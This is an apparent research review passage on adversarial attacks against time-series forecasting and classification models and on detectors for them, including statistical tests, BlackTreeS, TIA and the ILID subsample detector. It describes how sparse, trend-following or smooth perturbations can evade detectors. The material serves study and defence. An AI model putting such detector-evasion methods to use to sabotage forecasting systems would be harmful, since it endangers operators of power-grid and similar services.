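Attacks on image classifiers are also hard to compare, because some researchers report an attack's success rate at one budget and others report the median size of its perturbations, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy and attack success against the perturbation budget, up to a budget at which the attack always succeeds. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) makes such a curve the main evaluation tool.

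A sparse attack on a forecaster has two budgets, amplitude ε and sparsity r, so the experimenter needs to plot forecasting error against ε for each value of r. A horizontal line across these curves gives the amplitudes that cause equal error. The experimenter can then compare detection at several error levels, in case the result holds at only one.

A fair comparison also needs detection rates over a range of budgets, because a stronger attack isn't always easier to detect. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested an image detector that combines two scores. As the budget grew, one score generally became better at separating adversarial images from clean ones, while the other often got worse. A sparse and a dense attack with equal effect may differ severalfold in amplitude, so a different kind of score could work best on each.

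Matching the attacks on average damage is not enough to make the comparison fair. Suppose a dense attack raises the error by 0.2 in each of two windows, while a sparse attack raises it by 0.4 in one and not at all in the other, so both average 0.2. If the detector catches only the harmful sparse input, the sparse attack has a FAR of 50%, even though the missed input did no damage.

Ma and colleagues used the average error for each dataset to check that their attacks succeeded. But when they examined individual adversarial inputs that had evaded their detector, they estimated that about 30% had no harmful effect. In 7 of the 21 cases they list, neither the MAE nor the MSE was higher than for the clean input.

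*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a search that can match attacks input by input. For each image, it looks for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. An image attack succeeds when the label changes, whereas a forecasting experiment has to define success. A version for forecasting could work as follows:

1. Choose a level of damage, such as an average shift of 0.3 from the clean forecast.
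2. For each window, use binary search to find the smallest ε at which the dense attack reaches that level.
3. Do the same for the sparse attack at each value of r.
4. Keep only the windows in which both attacks reach the level and raise the error against the true values. Report how many windows each attack lost.
5. Run the detector on the remaining pairs, with the same threshold for both attacks.

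Applying the filter to both attacks matters because an attack that succeeds only on easy windows would otherwise be tested against the detector on a different set of inputs. The search also assumes that the effect rises with ε, so it can go wrong where an attack overshoots its target. It finds the smallest ε for a particular attack, and a better attack might succeed with a smaller one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* therefore also plots success against the number of iterations or queries, which is useful here because choosing timesteps can make a sparse attack require much more computation than a dense one.

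The detection rates need confidence intervals. If a detector misses 5 of 100 independent windows, the 95% interval for its FAR is about 1.6% to 11.3%, and for 10 misses it is about 4.9% to 17.6%. With separate test sets, an experimenter would need about 430 windows per attack for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true FARs of 5% and 10%. Testing both attacks on the same windows usually reduces that number, because the experimenter can count the windows where only one attack evaded the detector. Attacks with a random component, such as PGD's starting point or DGA's test signal, also need repeated runs.

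Even these intervals may be too narrow, because neighbouring windows tend to resemble one another. The six evading inputs that Ma and colleagues list for the Northern Illinois data are numbered 123, 197, 199, 200, 201 and 202. If the numbering follows time, five of the six misses come from one short period and may share a cause. Resampling blocks of consecutive windows, rather than single windows, would allow for this.

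## Why statistics computed over the whole sequence can miss a sparse attack

A whole-sequence detector may assume that an attack leaves evidence throughout the window, so that pooling all the timesteps makes the attack easier to detect. It may also make the stronger assumption that the attacker altered every part of the window, so that the attack can be detected from any part. Ma and colleagues' detector, which compares forecasts made from subsamples of the window, relies on the stronger assumption. Statisticians have worked out when pooling helps.

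### Two tests on the same residuals

Suppose a detector predicts each of the 256 values in a window and divides each prediction error by its usual size. On clean data, these scaled errors, or residuals, are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. A sum-of-squares test adds the squares of all 256 residuals, while a largest-deviation test uses only the residual furthest from zero. For a false rejection rate of 1%, the thresholds are about 311.6 for the sum and 4.11 for the largest deviation. The last two columns show the share of attacked windows that each test flags.

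| Attack | Energy | Sum of squares | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 timesteps shifted by 5 | 50 | 41% | 96% |
| 256 timesteps shifted by 0.5 | 64 | 61% | 4% |

On clean windows, the sum of squares averages 256, with a standard deviation of 22.6. The sparse attack raises the average by 50, slightly less than the distance to the threshold. Each altered timestep stands out on its own, but the sum also includes the random variation of the 254 unaltered timesteps. This effect, called dilution, gets worse in longer windows. With the same two shifts in a window of 1,024 timesteps, the sum-of-squares test detects only about 11% of attacks, while the largest-deviation test still detects 92%.

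The dense attack shifts each of the 256 residuals by 0.5, which is well within the normal variation of any single residual. The largest deviation therefore hardly changes, but the shifts add up in a statistic computed over the whole sequence.

By the formula for a linear forecaster, these two attacks would move the forecast equally if the two altered timesteps carried 10% of the total weight. The example can therefore serve as a comparison of two attacks with the same effect, and which one is harder to detect depends on the test.

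With independent residuals, the sum-of-squares test responds only to the total energy of the perturbation. It catches 41% of attacks with an energy of 50 whether the attacker alters two timesteps or all of them. A sparse attack is harder for this test to detect than a dense one only if it achieves the same effect with less energy. The largest-deviation test depends heavily on how the attacker distributes the energy:

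| Timesteps altered | Shift at each | Sum of squares | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | 41% | 96% |
| 5 | 3.16 | 41% | 61% |
| 10 | 2.24 | 41% | 27% |
| 20 | 1.58 | 41% | 12% |
| 102 | 0.70 | 41% | 4% |
| 256 | 0.44 | 41% | 3% |

The largest-deviation test loses its advantage between five and ten altered timesteps. Both tests give almost the same result for an attack on 102 timesteps, or 40% of the window, as for an attack on all 256. Ma and colleagues' sparse attack altered 40% of the timesteps, so dilution gives little reason to expect a whole-sequence detector to miss it.

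An attacker who knows the detector's predictions can hide changes more easily than these figures suggest. Raising a value by 5 turns a residual of −2.5 into +2.5, which leaves its square and absolute value unchanged. Any residual between −4.11 and −0.89 stays below the largest-deviation threshold after a shift of +5, and a clean window has about 48 such residuals on average. However, the attacker also needs timesteps that matter to the forecast, and changes may not be easy to hide there.

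### How few timesteps count as sparse

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, give a general account of when each test works. They write the number of altered values as

S = p^(1 − α)

where p is the total number of values and α measures sparsity. For α up to 1/2, the sum-of-squares test is essentially optimal as p grows. The largest-deviation test is optimal for α of 3/4 or more. Between 1/2 and 3/4, neither is optimal, and each can fail completely on attacks that a better test would catch.

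For p = 256, α = 1/2 means 16 altered timesteps and α = 3/4 means four. In a 96-hour window, the boundary at α = 1/2 is √96, or about 9.8 timesteps. An attack on 10% of that window, such as Liu and Jiang's, alters nine timesteps, close to that boundary. Many attacks that researchers call sparse are dense by this standard.

A third test, higher criticism, covers the gap between 1/2 and 3/4. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud to find 11 significant at the 5% level, even though chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was surprisingly large.

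Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended this from one significance level to many:

HC = max over a of √p · (F(a) − a) / √(a(1 − a))

Here F(a) is the share of residuals that are significant at level a. One attack in the table shifts ten timesteps by 2.24. At the 1% level, a clean window of 256 timesteps contains 2.56 significant residuals on average, and the attacked window contains about 6.1. The excess is 2.2 standard deviations, even if no single residual is extreme enough to trigger the largest-deviation test. Because HC takes the maximum over many levels, its threshold has to be higher than that of a test at one level.

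A residual's p-value is the probability that a clean residual would be at least as extreme. Donoho and Jin also found that the smallest p-value can dominate HC on clean data. It often carries little information about the attack, so they recommend ignoring p-values below 1/p for samples of moderate size.

How large must the altered values be? Write the shift at each altered timestep as

A = √(2r log p)

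and define the detection boundary

ρ(α) = α − 1/2 for 1/2 < α < 3/4

ρ(α) = (1 − √(1 − α))² for 3/4 ≤ α < 1

If r is below ρ(α), no test does better than guessing as p grows. If r is above ρ(α), the error rates of higher criticism tend to zero, and the statistic can be computed without knowing the number or size of the altered values. The largest-deviation test needs r to exceed (1 − √(1 − α))² at every level of sparsity, which is stricter than r > ρ(α) when α is below 3/4.

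Pooling fails in this range because random variation in a sum of p terms grows roughly as √p, while fewer than √p altered values contribute to the signal. Donoho and Jin prove that Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values by adding their logarithms, cannot detect such an attack in the limit if A is at most √(2 log p).

These limits apply to very large p, but forecasting windows are short. To detect a single altered value, the sum-of-squares test needs a shift that grows as p^(1/4), and the largest-deviation test needs one on the order of √(2 log p). The two shifts are about 32 and 5.3 for a million values, but 4 and 3.3 for 256. The boundary is also inaccurate at this scale. With eight of 256 timesteps altered, it implies that the largest-deviation test begins to work at a shift of about 1.3, but at that shift the test would catch only 3% of attacks with a false rejection rate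 of 1%. Donoho and Jin's simulation used a million observations, with 1,000 of them shifted by about 2.

The theory is still a good guide to designing a detector. Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that combining the sum-of-squares test with higher criticism covers the whole range of sparsity. Even the two simple tests, each set to a false rejection rate of 0.5%, together catch at least 94% of the sparse attacks in the original example and at least 51% of the dense ones. Covering both cases lowers detection by about ten percentage points on the dense attack and very little on the sparse one.

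### What correlation changes

Real residuals are rarely independent. If a detector underestimates electricity demand at 3 p.m., it probably underestimates it at 4 p.m. too. This correlation makes the sum of squares vary more between clean windows, so the detector needs a higher threshold. Suppose each residual is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, with the noise scaled so that the residuals still have a variance of 1. The standard deviation of the sum over 256 timesteps then rises from 22.6 to about 70. Two shifts of 5 add 50 to the sum, so the test misses them more often than it would if the residuals were independent.

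A detector that knows the correlation can remove it, which is called whitening. In this example, it subtracts 0.9 times the previous residual from each one and divides the result by 0.436, the standard deviation of the fresh noise. A perturbation of size 1 then changes in different ways depending on its shape:

| Perturbation before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|
| One timestep raised by 1 | 2.29 at that timestep, −2.06 at the next |
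| Every timestep raised by 1 | 0.23 at almost every timestep |
| Alternating +1 and −1 | ±4.36 at almost every timestep |

Whitening makes an isolated change easier to see, and a jagged dense perturbation easier still. It nearly removes a constant shift because the shift looks like ordinary slow variation. Detection on a correlated series therefore depends on the perturbation's smoothness as well as its sparsity, and a smooth dense attack may be harder to detect than a sparse one.

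Hall and Jin developed a form of higher criticism for correlated data. According to Arias-Castro and colleagues, it remains optimal when the effects of correlation fade quickly enough with distance. This assumes the detector knows the correlations, but in practice it has to estimate them from clean data, and they may change with the season or after new equipment is installed.

Higher criticism also assumes a known distribution for clean values. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) develops alternatives that don't. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reviews extensions to cases where altered values differ from clean ones in variance as well as mean. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to several measurements at once, as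 in a multi-sensor series, without losing its optimality.

### BlackTreeS against a reconstruction detector

In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (AAAI 2023), Ding, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a sparse attack evades a detector that pools errors across the sequence. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a series and then reconstructs it. It was trained on clean data, so it should reconstruct clean series well and altered ones badly. It flags a series if the total reconstruction error is large.

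The attack, BlackTreeS, tries to make a classifier return a label chosen by the attacker. It has no access to gradients, so it searches for influential timesteps with a tree:

1. Divide the series into four stretches.
2. Raise all the values in one stretch by a small amount and record how much the classifier's loss changes. Repeat this for each stretch.
3. Keep the K stretches with the largest changes and divide each into four.
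4. Repeat until the stretches are single timesteps.
5. Estimate the gradient separately at each selected timestep and alter the values.
6. If the attack hasn't succeeded, search again for more timesteps.

The researchers used K = 20 and allowed at most 100 altered positions. In a series of 315 timesteps, the search scores 4, 16, 64 and 80 stretches in its first four rounds, 164 in total, and is left with stretches of one or two timesteps. Scoring every timestep separately would take 315 queries, so the search needs perhaps 40% fewer.

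The search can miss an important stretch because it moves every value in the stretch in the same direction. If raising one value increases the loss and raising its neighbour reduces it, the effects may cancel. Ding and colleagues compared the stretch scores with the true gradients and report that the scores were 81% to 88% accurate at selecting the 50 most influential positions, while estimating each position separately was 92% to 96% accurate.

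They tested five classifiers on three datasets. In UWave, the main dataset, each series has 315 timesteps of three measurements each. It has eight classes and 88 test series. The table shows their results for two classifiers, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN). An attack succeeds if the classifier returns the attacker's chosen label. PGD is white-box, and the other three attacks are black-box. Only BlackTreeS is sparse.

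| Attack on UWave | LSTM: success | LSTM: detected | CNN: success | CNN: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 21.6% | 27.3% | 58.0% | 95.5% |
| SPSA | 19.3% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| AutoZOOM | 19.3% | 90.9% | 100% | 100% |
| BlackTreeS | 27.3% | 6.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

On the LSTM, BlackTreeS succeeded more often than AutoZOOM and had a detection rate of 6.8%, compared with 90.9% for AutoZOOM. But PGD, a dense attack, had a detection rate of only 27.3% on the same classifier. AutoZOOM and SPSA estimate gradients from random changes to the whole input, which may add noise that the autoencoder easily detects. Much of the difference between AutoZOOM and BlackTreeS in detection rate may therefore come from avoiding a poor gradient estimate.

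The LSTM detection rates also include attacks that failed. BlackTreeS succeeded on 24 of the 88 series, and its 6.8% detection rate matches six detections out of 88 but no whole number out of 24. At least 18 of its successful attacks must therefore have evaded the detector, compared with at most eight of AutoZOOM's. The published rates are consistent with any number of PGD's 19 successful attacks evading the detector, from none to all, so the LSTM results don't establish that BlackTreeS was the better attack overall.

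The CNN results are more convincing and show a clear advantage for the sparse attack. AutoZOOM and BlackTreeS both succeeded on every series, but the detector caught all 88 of AutoZOOM's inputs and only five of BlackTreeS's. At most four of PGD's 51 successes evaded detection.

Even so, two attacks with a 100% success rate may not be equally strong. AutoZOOM might have succeeded just as often with smaller changes, and the detector might then have missed more of its adversarial examples.

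The attacks probably also differed in energy. All had an amplitude bound of 0.3, so a dense attack that uses the full bound on all 945 values has an energy of about 85, while one that alters 100 values has an energy of at most 9. The researchers don't report the energies, but a large difference would lower the sparse attack's total reconstruction error even without dilution.

Ding and colleagues chose a sparse attack to reduce the ℓ2 norm. They found that a perturbation of UWave needed an ℓ2 norm below 0.08 to evade the detector, and calculated that a dense attack could change each value by less than 0.0001 on average. They estimated that altering only one position in 50 would allow changes of 0.005. If 0.08 is an ordinary ℓ2 norm, both figures are too low, because they divide the norm by the number of values changed instead of its square root. The correct limits would be about 0.0026 for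 a dense attack and 0.018 for the sparse one, so concentrating the perturbation would allow changes about seven times as large, not 50 times.

A single change of 0.3 would give an ℓ2 norm of 0.3, which is well above 0.08. So either BlackTreeS usually made much smaller changes than its bound allowed, or the autoencoder doesn't respond to the ℓ2 norm alone.

The best evidence on the role of sparsity comes from a version that picks positions at random. It alters the same number of positions as BlackTreeS and estimates gradients in the same way. These are averages over the five classifiers:

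| Dataset | Tree search: success | Tree search: detected | Random positions: success | Random positions: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWave | 57.5% | 14.3% | 27.5% | 49.8% |
| Climate | 70.3% | 21.0% | 50.3% | 55.0% |
| Eye | 93.8% | 22.0% | 82.3% | 53.5% |

The detector flagged about half of the attacks at random positions, so altering few positions doesn't by itself make an attack hard to detect. On UWave, it flagged an average of 91.8% of AutoZOOM attacks. Switching from AutoZOOM to random positions lowered that rate by 42 percentage points, and choosing the positions by tree search lowered it by another 35.5. The 42-point drop can't all be attributed to sparsity, because the gradient estimate also changed. The tree search may lower detection because influential positions need smaller changes, or because the autoencoder reconstructs those positions differently.

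The published tables don't include a false rejection rate, so they don't show how strict the detector was. They also don't include results for a local detector. The researchers could have tested one on the same inputs by flagging any series whose largest reconstruction error at a single timestep was too high. If that caught most of the attacks that the total error missed, dilution would be the likely explanation, but if it missed them too, the perturbations were probably small.

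### An attack that follows the local trend

Researchers often treat an attack that alters fewer values as stealthier. Shen, Yao and colleagues argue in *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models* that sparse changes are harder for people to notice. One of their attacks starts with a successful perturbation, resets its smallest change to zero, optimises the rest again and repeats. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification* that altering fewer values isn't always enough to evade a detector.

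Their detector builds on earlier work by Abdu-Aguye and colleagues. It computes two kinds of statistic over the whole series and passes them to a support vector machine, a standard classifier, which decides whether the series is adversarial. Sample entropy measures how irregular a series is:

SE = −log(A / B)

B is the number of pairs of stretches of length w that match within a tolerance, and A is the same count for stretches of length w + 1. The tolerance is usually 0.2 times the standard deviation of the series. A smooth, repetitive series has low entropy because stretches that match usually still match when each is extended by one step.

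FGSM disrupts these matches in flat parts of a series. If the standard deviation is 1 and the attack pushes two nearly equal values by 0.1 in opposite directions, they end up about 0.2 apart, the full tolerance. A sparse attack disrupts few matches. In a series of 128 timesteps with w = 3, changing one value affects at most four of the 125 stretches of length w + 1.

The other statistic, detrended fluctuation, computes a running total of each value's deviation from the mean, then fits a straight line to each short block of the total and measures the typical distance from the lines. Raising one value shifts the later totals by nearly the same amount, and the fitted lines absorb most of that shift, so the main effect is in the block containing the raised value. But the measure squares the distances, so one large increase can still raise it noticeably.

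Kim and colleagues show both effects on a series of 128 timesteps. BIM+DE starts with a dense BIM perturbation and uses differential evolution to remove as many changes as it can. SparseFool minimises the number of altered values but doesn't limit their size. TIA, the trend-adaptive interval attack, is their own method.

| Input | Timesteps altered | Sample entropy | Detrended fluctuation | Detected |
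|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 0.08 | 0.08 | – |
| BIM | 128 | 0.30 | 0.11 | Yes |
| BIM+DE | 65 | 0.29 | 0.09 | Yes |
| SparseFool | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 | Yes |
| TIA | 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | No |

Altering half the timesteps raised the entropy almost as much as altering all of them. SparseFool left the entropy unchanged, but its four large changes affected the fluctuation more than BIM's 128 small ones did. A whole-sequence statistic can therefore detect a very sparse attack if the attacker has to make large changes.

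TIA avoids this with two additions to BIM. One limits changes according to how much the series varies locally. At timestep t, the limit is

ε · σ_t / σ_max

where σ_t is a measure of spread over five consecutive values and σ_max is its largest value in the series. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can change a value by 0.1 where the series varies most, but only by 0.02 where the spread is a fifth of that. TIA enforces this limit through a penalty that applies only while the classifier is already giving a wrong label, so an attack that hasn't succeeded yet may exceed it.

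The other addition chooses which timesteps to alter. At each of 20 steps, TIA sums the gradient over every run of five timesteps, keeps the perturbation in runs whose totals exceed a threshold and resets the rest to zero. If the attack hasn't succeeded after ten steps, TIA lowers the threshold. As written, the formula sums signed gradients, so positive and negative values can cancel. It also favours runs where raising the values helps the attack over those where lowering them would help just as much.

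Kim and colleagues tested TIA on 55 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection for time series classification, with three types of classifier. Their detection rate is the detector's accuracy in telling clean series from adversarial ones, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The table shows the averages, including those for each addition separately.

| Attack | Fully connected | CNN | LSTM |
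|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| BIM with the trend limit only | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| BIM with interval selection only | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| TIA (both) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Interval selection alone achieved 88% to 94% of TIA's total reduction in the detection rate, and the trend limit alone achieved 71% to 80%. These shares add to more than 100% because using either one leaves little for the other to improve. The trend limit doesn't require the attack to be sparse, so an attacker can evade this detector fairly well either by changing few timesteps or by changing many less conspicuously.

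Kim and colleagues don't report how often each partial version fooled the classifiers, so the partial versions may be weaker attacks. They found that the full attack succeeded about as often as BIM, so those two are roughly matched in effect. Choosing the same number of timesteps at random gave a lower success rate than TIA on every dataset.

SparseFool remained easy to detect in another test on five of the datasets. Its average detection rate was 0.89, compared with 0.92 for BIM, 0.84 for BIM+DE and 0.62 for TIA. Kim and colleagues say they used the CNN for this test, but their BIM and TIA figures match those they report elsewhere for the fully connected network.

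Detection also depends on the type of series. On the Rock dataset, the detector was close to guessing even against BIM, with accuracies of 0.50 to 0.52. On Meat, it caught nearly all the BIM attacks (0.98 to 1.00) and still had accuracies of 0.69 to 0.75 against TIA. Kim and colleagues suggest that perturbations are harder to detect in naturally irregular series. In the two-test example, the same change is a small fraction of a standard deviation in a noisy series but may be several in a smooth one.

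Unlike BIM, TIA is an adaptive attack, designed around the weaknesses of this kind of detector. To make the comparison harder for TIA, Kim and colleagues trained a new detector on examples from FGSM, BIM and TIA together, and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled both the detector and the classifier. With the CNN, TIA succeeded 53% of the time, BIM 16% and FGSM 6%. TIA's success rate fell to 48% when they widened the runs from five timesteps to 13, which altered more of each series. The new detector still used statistics computed over the whole series, so the test doesn't show whether a detector that examined short stretches separately would have caught the same attacks.

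## A detector that compares forecasts from subsamples, tested on a sparse attack

Ma and colleagues' detector, ILID, relies on the ability of time-series foundation models to accept windows of any length, while most conventional forecasters need a fixed length. ILID subsamples the window in several ways, forecasts from each subsample and flags the window if the forecasts differ too much. An earlier defence for speech recognition similarly compares the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole.

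The premise is that a perturbation optimised over the full window doesn't transfer to a subsample. The attacker chose the changes to work together, so when most of the timesteps are missing, the remaining changes are no longer the ones the attacker would have picked, and they should distort each subsample's forecast differently. A clean series should give much the same forecast whichever subsample is used.

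### From one window to several forecasts

The method has five steps:

1. Choose a stride n, usually 2, 3 or 4.
2. Take every n-th value, starting from each of the first n timesteps in turn. A stride of 2 gives one subsample of odd timesteps and one of even timesteps.
3. Run the forecasting model on each subsample.
4. Compute the similarity of every pair of forecasts and average the results. Strides of 2, 3 and 4 give one, three and six pairs.
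5. Flag the window if the average is below a threshold.

The similarity measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sequences rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It ignores differences in level and scale.

Even without an attack, the forecasts don't agree perfectly, because the subsamples are offset in time. With hourly data and a stride of 2, one subsample gives forecasts for the first, third and fifth future hours, and the other for the second, fourth and sixth. If the series were a pure 24-hour wave and every forecast were exact, matching the forecasts position by position would give a correlation of 0.97 at stride 2. The average across pairs of subsamples would be 0.93 at stride 3 and 0.89 at stride 4. Ma and colleagues' thresholds for TimeGPT also fall as the stride increases on two of their three datasets, for example from 0.915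 to 0.885 to 0.787 on electricity transformer data.

To set the threshold, ILID computes the average similarity for each clean window and uses the second-lowest score, so exactly one clean window falls below it. Ma and colleagues call this a preset FRR of 1% when there are 100 clean windows.

That figure is too low for new data. A new clean window is equally likely to take any of 101 places in the ranking, and two of those places are below the threshold, so the expected FRR is about 2%. The threshold is also unstable because it depends on the two most extreme windows. With 100 independent clean windows, the true FRR would lie between 0.2% and 5.4% in 95% of calibrations, even if the series' behaviour never changed.

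ILID needs no access to the model's parameters, so it works on closed models such as TimeGPT, but it needs n extra forecasts per window. Ma and colleagues paid $99 a month for 10,000 TimeGPT requests. At stride 4, each window would take five requests, including the ordinary forecast, so 10,000 requests would cover 2,000 windows.

### An example with eight timesteps

Suppose the window is (1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 4, 3) and the forecaster predicts that the last four values will repeat. Its forecast from the full window is (7, 8, 4, 3). The odd timesteps form the subsample (1, 4, 7, 4) and the even ones form (2, 5, 8, 3). Each subsample has only four values, so its forecast is a copy of it. The correlation between these two forecasts is 0.93, which is above the assumed threshold of 0.85.

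| Change to the window | Similarity | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | No |
| Timestep 5 lowered by 3, timestep 7 raised by 3 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Timesteps 5 and 6 both raised by 3 | 0.97 | No |
| Timesteps 3 and 5 lowered by 2.12, the other six raised by 2.12 | 0.07 | Yes |
| All eight timesteps raised by 2.12 | 0.93 | No |

All four attacks move the full-window forecast by the same amount, a total squared change of 18. The two sparse attacks also have the same energy and amplitude, but ILID flags only one of them. It misses the attack that raises timesteps 5 and 6 together, because this puts the same change in the same place in both subsamples, so the two forecasts are wrong in the same way and still agree.

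In this example, whether ILID catches an attack depends on how the perturbation differs between neighbouring timesteps, not on how sparse it is. The DGA attack of Liu and colleagues should therefore be easy to catch, because it takes its signs from a random signal and they vary from one timestep to the next. A smooth perturbation should be harder to catch. Shi and colleagues mention gradual shifts as one way an attacker on a local control centre might try to avoid detection, but they don't test ILID against them.

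### Results against dense attacks

Ma and colleagues tested ILID against DGA on three models and three hourly datasets: the oil temperature of a transformer in China, electricity consumption in Northern Illinois, and electricity consumption in Romania. Each entry below is the FRR followed by the FAR.

| Model and stride | Transformer | Northern Illinois | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT, stride 2 | 1.5% / 3.0% | 4.5% / 4.5% | 0% / 7.3% |
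| TimeGPT, stride 3 | 4.5% / 0% | 5.2% / 2.2% | 0% / 3.7% |
| TimeGPT, stride 4 | 0% / 3.0% | 0.7% / 0.7% | 0% / 6.1% |
| TimeLLM, stride 3 or 4 | 7.2% / 8.7% | 3.5% / 0.9% | 1.0% / 2.0% |
| TimesFM, stride 3 | 2.9% / 1.9% | 3.9% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% |

ILID caught more than 90% of the adversarial windows in every test. The differences between the cells are mostly too small to interpret. TimeGPT's transformer test had 66 clean windows and 66 adversarial ones, so a FAR of 3.0% means two misses. The windows also overlap, since the dataset covers two years, or about 17,500 hours, and the 132 windows used for calibration and testing together contain more than 63,000 hourly values.

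Attacks that increase forecast error more are not always easier to detect. In Romania, DGA nearly tripled TimeGPT's MAE, from 0.154 to 0.423, yet the FAR reached 7.3%. In Northern Illinois, DGA raised TimeLLM's MAE by only 16%, and ILID missed one window in 113.

Ma and colleagues also ran the white-box attacks FGSM, BIM and PGD on TimesFM with the Northern Illinois data, at stride 3. The FAR was 0% for FGSM and BIM and 1% for PGD, with an FRR of 3.9% throughout. PGD did far more damage than DGA, but its strength didn't make it harder to detect, which fits ILID's premise. However, all three attacks were optimised only to distort the forecast and took no account of the subsamples. Zhang and colleagues had published white-box tests on foundation models seven months earlier, although Ma and colleagues state that nobody had run such attacks before.

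A second test, on the exchange rate between the US and Australian dollars, gave an FRR and an FAR of 2.9% with TimeLLM. This suggests the method isn't limited to series with a strong daily cycle.

Performance also depends on the similarity measure. At stride 2, with TimesFM on the Northern Illinois data, the Pearson correlation gave an FRR of 1.0% and a FAR of 6.8%. Ma and colleagues replaced it with 1/(1 + distance), using either the Euclidean or Manhattan distance between forecasts. Both versions had an FRR of 0% and a FAR of 1.0%. Unlike the correlation, a distance can detect a difference in level between forecasts that have the same shape, but it still can't detect an error common to all the subsamples.

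Another version updates the threshold as data arrive. Whenever ILID accepts a window, that window's similarity score replaces the oldest score in the reference set. In the same stride-2 test, this reduced the FAR from 6.8% to 3.9% but raised the FRR from 1.0% to 2.9%. As Ma and colleagues describe the rule, the threshold can never fall, because only scores at or above it enter the set. An attacker therefore can't lower it with inputs that ILID wrongly accepts. But if the series becomes harder to forecast consistently, say in a new season, ILID can't lower the threshold to adjust, and the FRR may keep rising.

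### The test on a sparse attack

Ma and colleagues treat Liu and Jiang's sparse attack as adaptive because it violates ILID's assumption that the attacker optimised a perturbation over the whole input. If most timesteps are intact, the subsamples might give nearly normal forecasts that agree with one another.

The attack hardly fits Ma and colleagues' own definition of adaptive, which requires the attacker to have full knowledge of the defence. Liu and Jiang designed it for limited access to the input, without reference to ILID, and it does nothing to keep the subsample forecasts similar.

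The test used TimesFM and the Northern Illinois data, with windows of 256 timesteps. At stride 4, each window gives four subsamples of 64 timesteps. The sparse attack altered 40% of the timesteps and did slightly less damage than DGA, the dense attack.

| Attack | Threshold | FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.794 | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Sparse, 40% of timesteps | 0.794 | 5.8% | 1.0% |

ILID therefore caught the sparse attack slightly more often. The percentages fit a test set of 103 adversarial windows, with two misses for the dense attack and one for the sparse attack. The 95% intervals are about 0.2% to 6.8% for the dense FAR and 0.02% to 5.3% for the sparse FAR, so either attack could be the harder one to detect.

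The test is evidence against a high failure rate. If the true FAR for this sparse attack were 20%, only one miss in 103 would be extremely unlikely. Even allowing for some similarity between windows, ILID can clearly catch an attack that leaves 60% of the window unchanged.

However, the choice of stride made the comparison less informative. Ma and colleagues had tried four subsample lengths on the same model and data with the dense attack:

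| Subsample length | FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| 153 | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 128 | 1.0% | 6.8% |
| 85 | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 5.8% | 1.9% |

The sparse test used only windows of length 64, where ILID wrongly flags about one clean window in 17. When a detector flags windows this readily, differences between attacks are hard to see. In a separate test on the transformer data, raising the preset false rejection rate from 1% to 3% cut the false acceptance rate from 8.7% to 2.9%. At length 128, the dense attack got seven windows past ILID, so a difference between the sparse and dense attacks would have been easier to see there.

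The sparse result also covers only one perturbation ratio, one dataset and one model. This test altered 40% of the input, while Liu and Jiang altered 10%. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues developed a selective attack that acts at fewer than 10% of timesteps and lowered another detector's score, but they didn't test it against ILID.

### Whether larger changes explain the result

Ma and colleagues attribute the lower FAR to the size of the changes. A sparse attack has to alter each chosen timestep by more, so leaving some of those timesteps out of a subsample should make the forecasts disagree more. This is plausible, but they ran no ablation to check it, and a difference of one window may be due to chance.

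The explanation also leaves out how stride sampling works. Every timestep belongs to exactly one of the four subsamples, so sampling spreads the altered values among them and removes none. With 102 altered timesteps in random positions, each subsample would typically contain 22 to 29 of them, and about 40% of its values would be altered, as in the full window. The subsamples' forecasts would disagree because each subsample contains different changes in different places.

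For the same reason, it is hard to predict what would happen if the attack altered 10% of the values. Each subsample would contain about six altered values, typically between four and eight, so the split would be proportionally less even. The changes would probably be larger too, and both effects would tend to make the forecasts differ. But with 90% of its values intact, each subsample might give a forecast close to the clean one, which would make the forecasts similar.

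If all the changes fall into a single subsample, averaging the pairs weakens ILID's response, because only three of the six pairs include the altered subsample. When the clean pairs have a similarity of 0.9, the average stays above 0.794 as long as the altered subsample's similarity to the others is at least 0.69. Statistics computed over a whole sequence are diluted in the same way, on a larger scale. Using the least similar pair instead of the average would avoid this, but the defender would need a new threshold.

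The eight-timestep example suggests a simple ablation. An experimenter could keep the number and size of the changes the same but either scatter them with mixed signs or group them in short runs that all move in one direction, after checking that both versions damage the full-window forecast to the same degree. If ILID caught both equally often, the size of the changes would be the better explanation, but if it missed more of the runs, their arrangement would matter more.

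### How much protection random sampling gives

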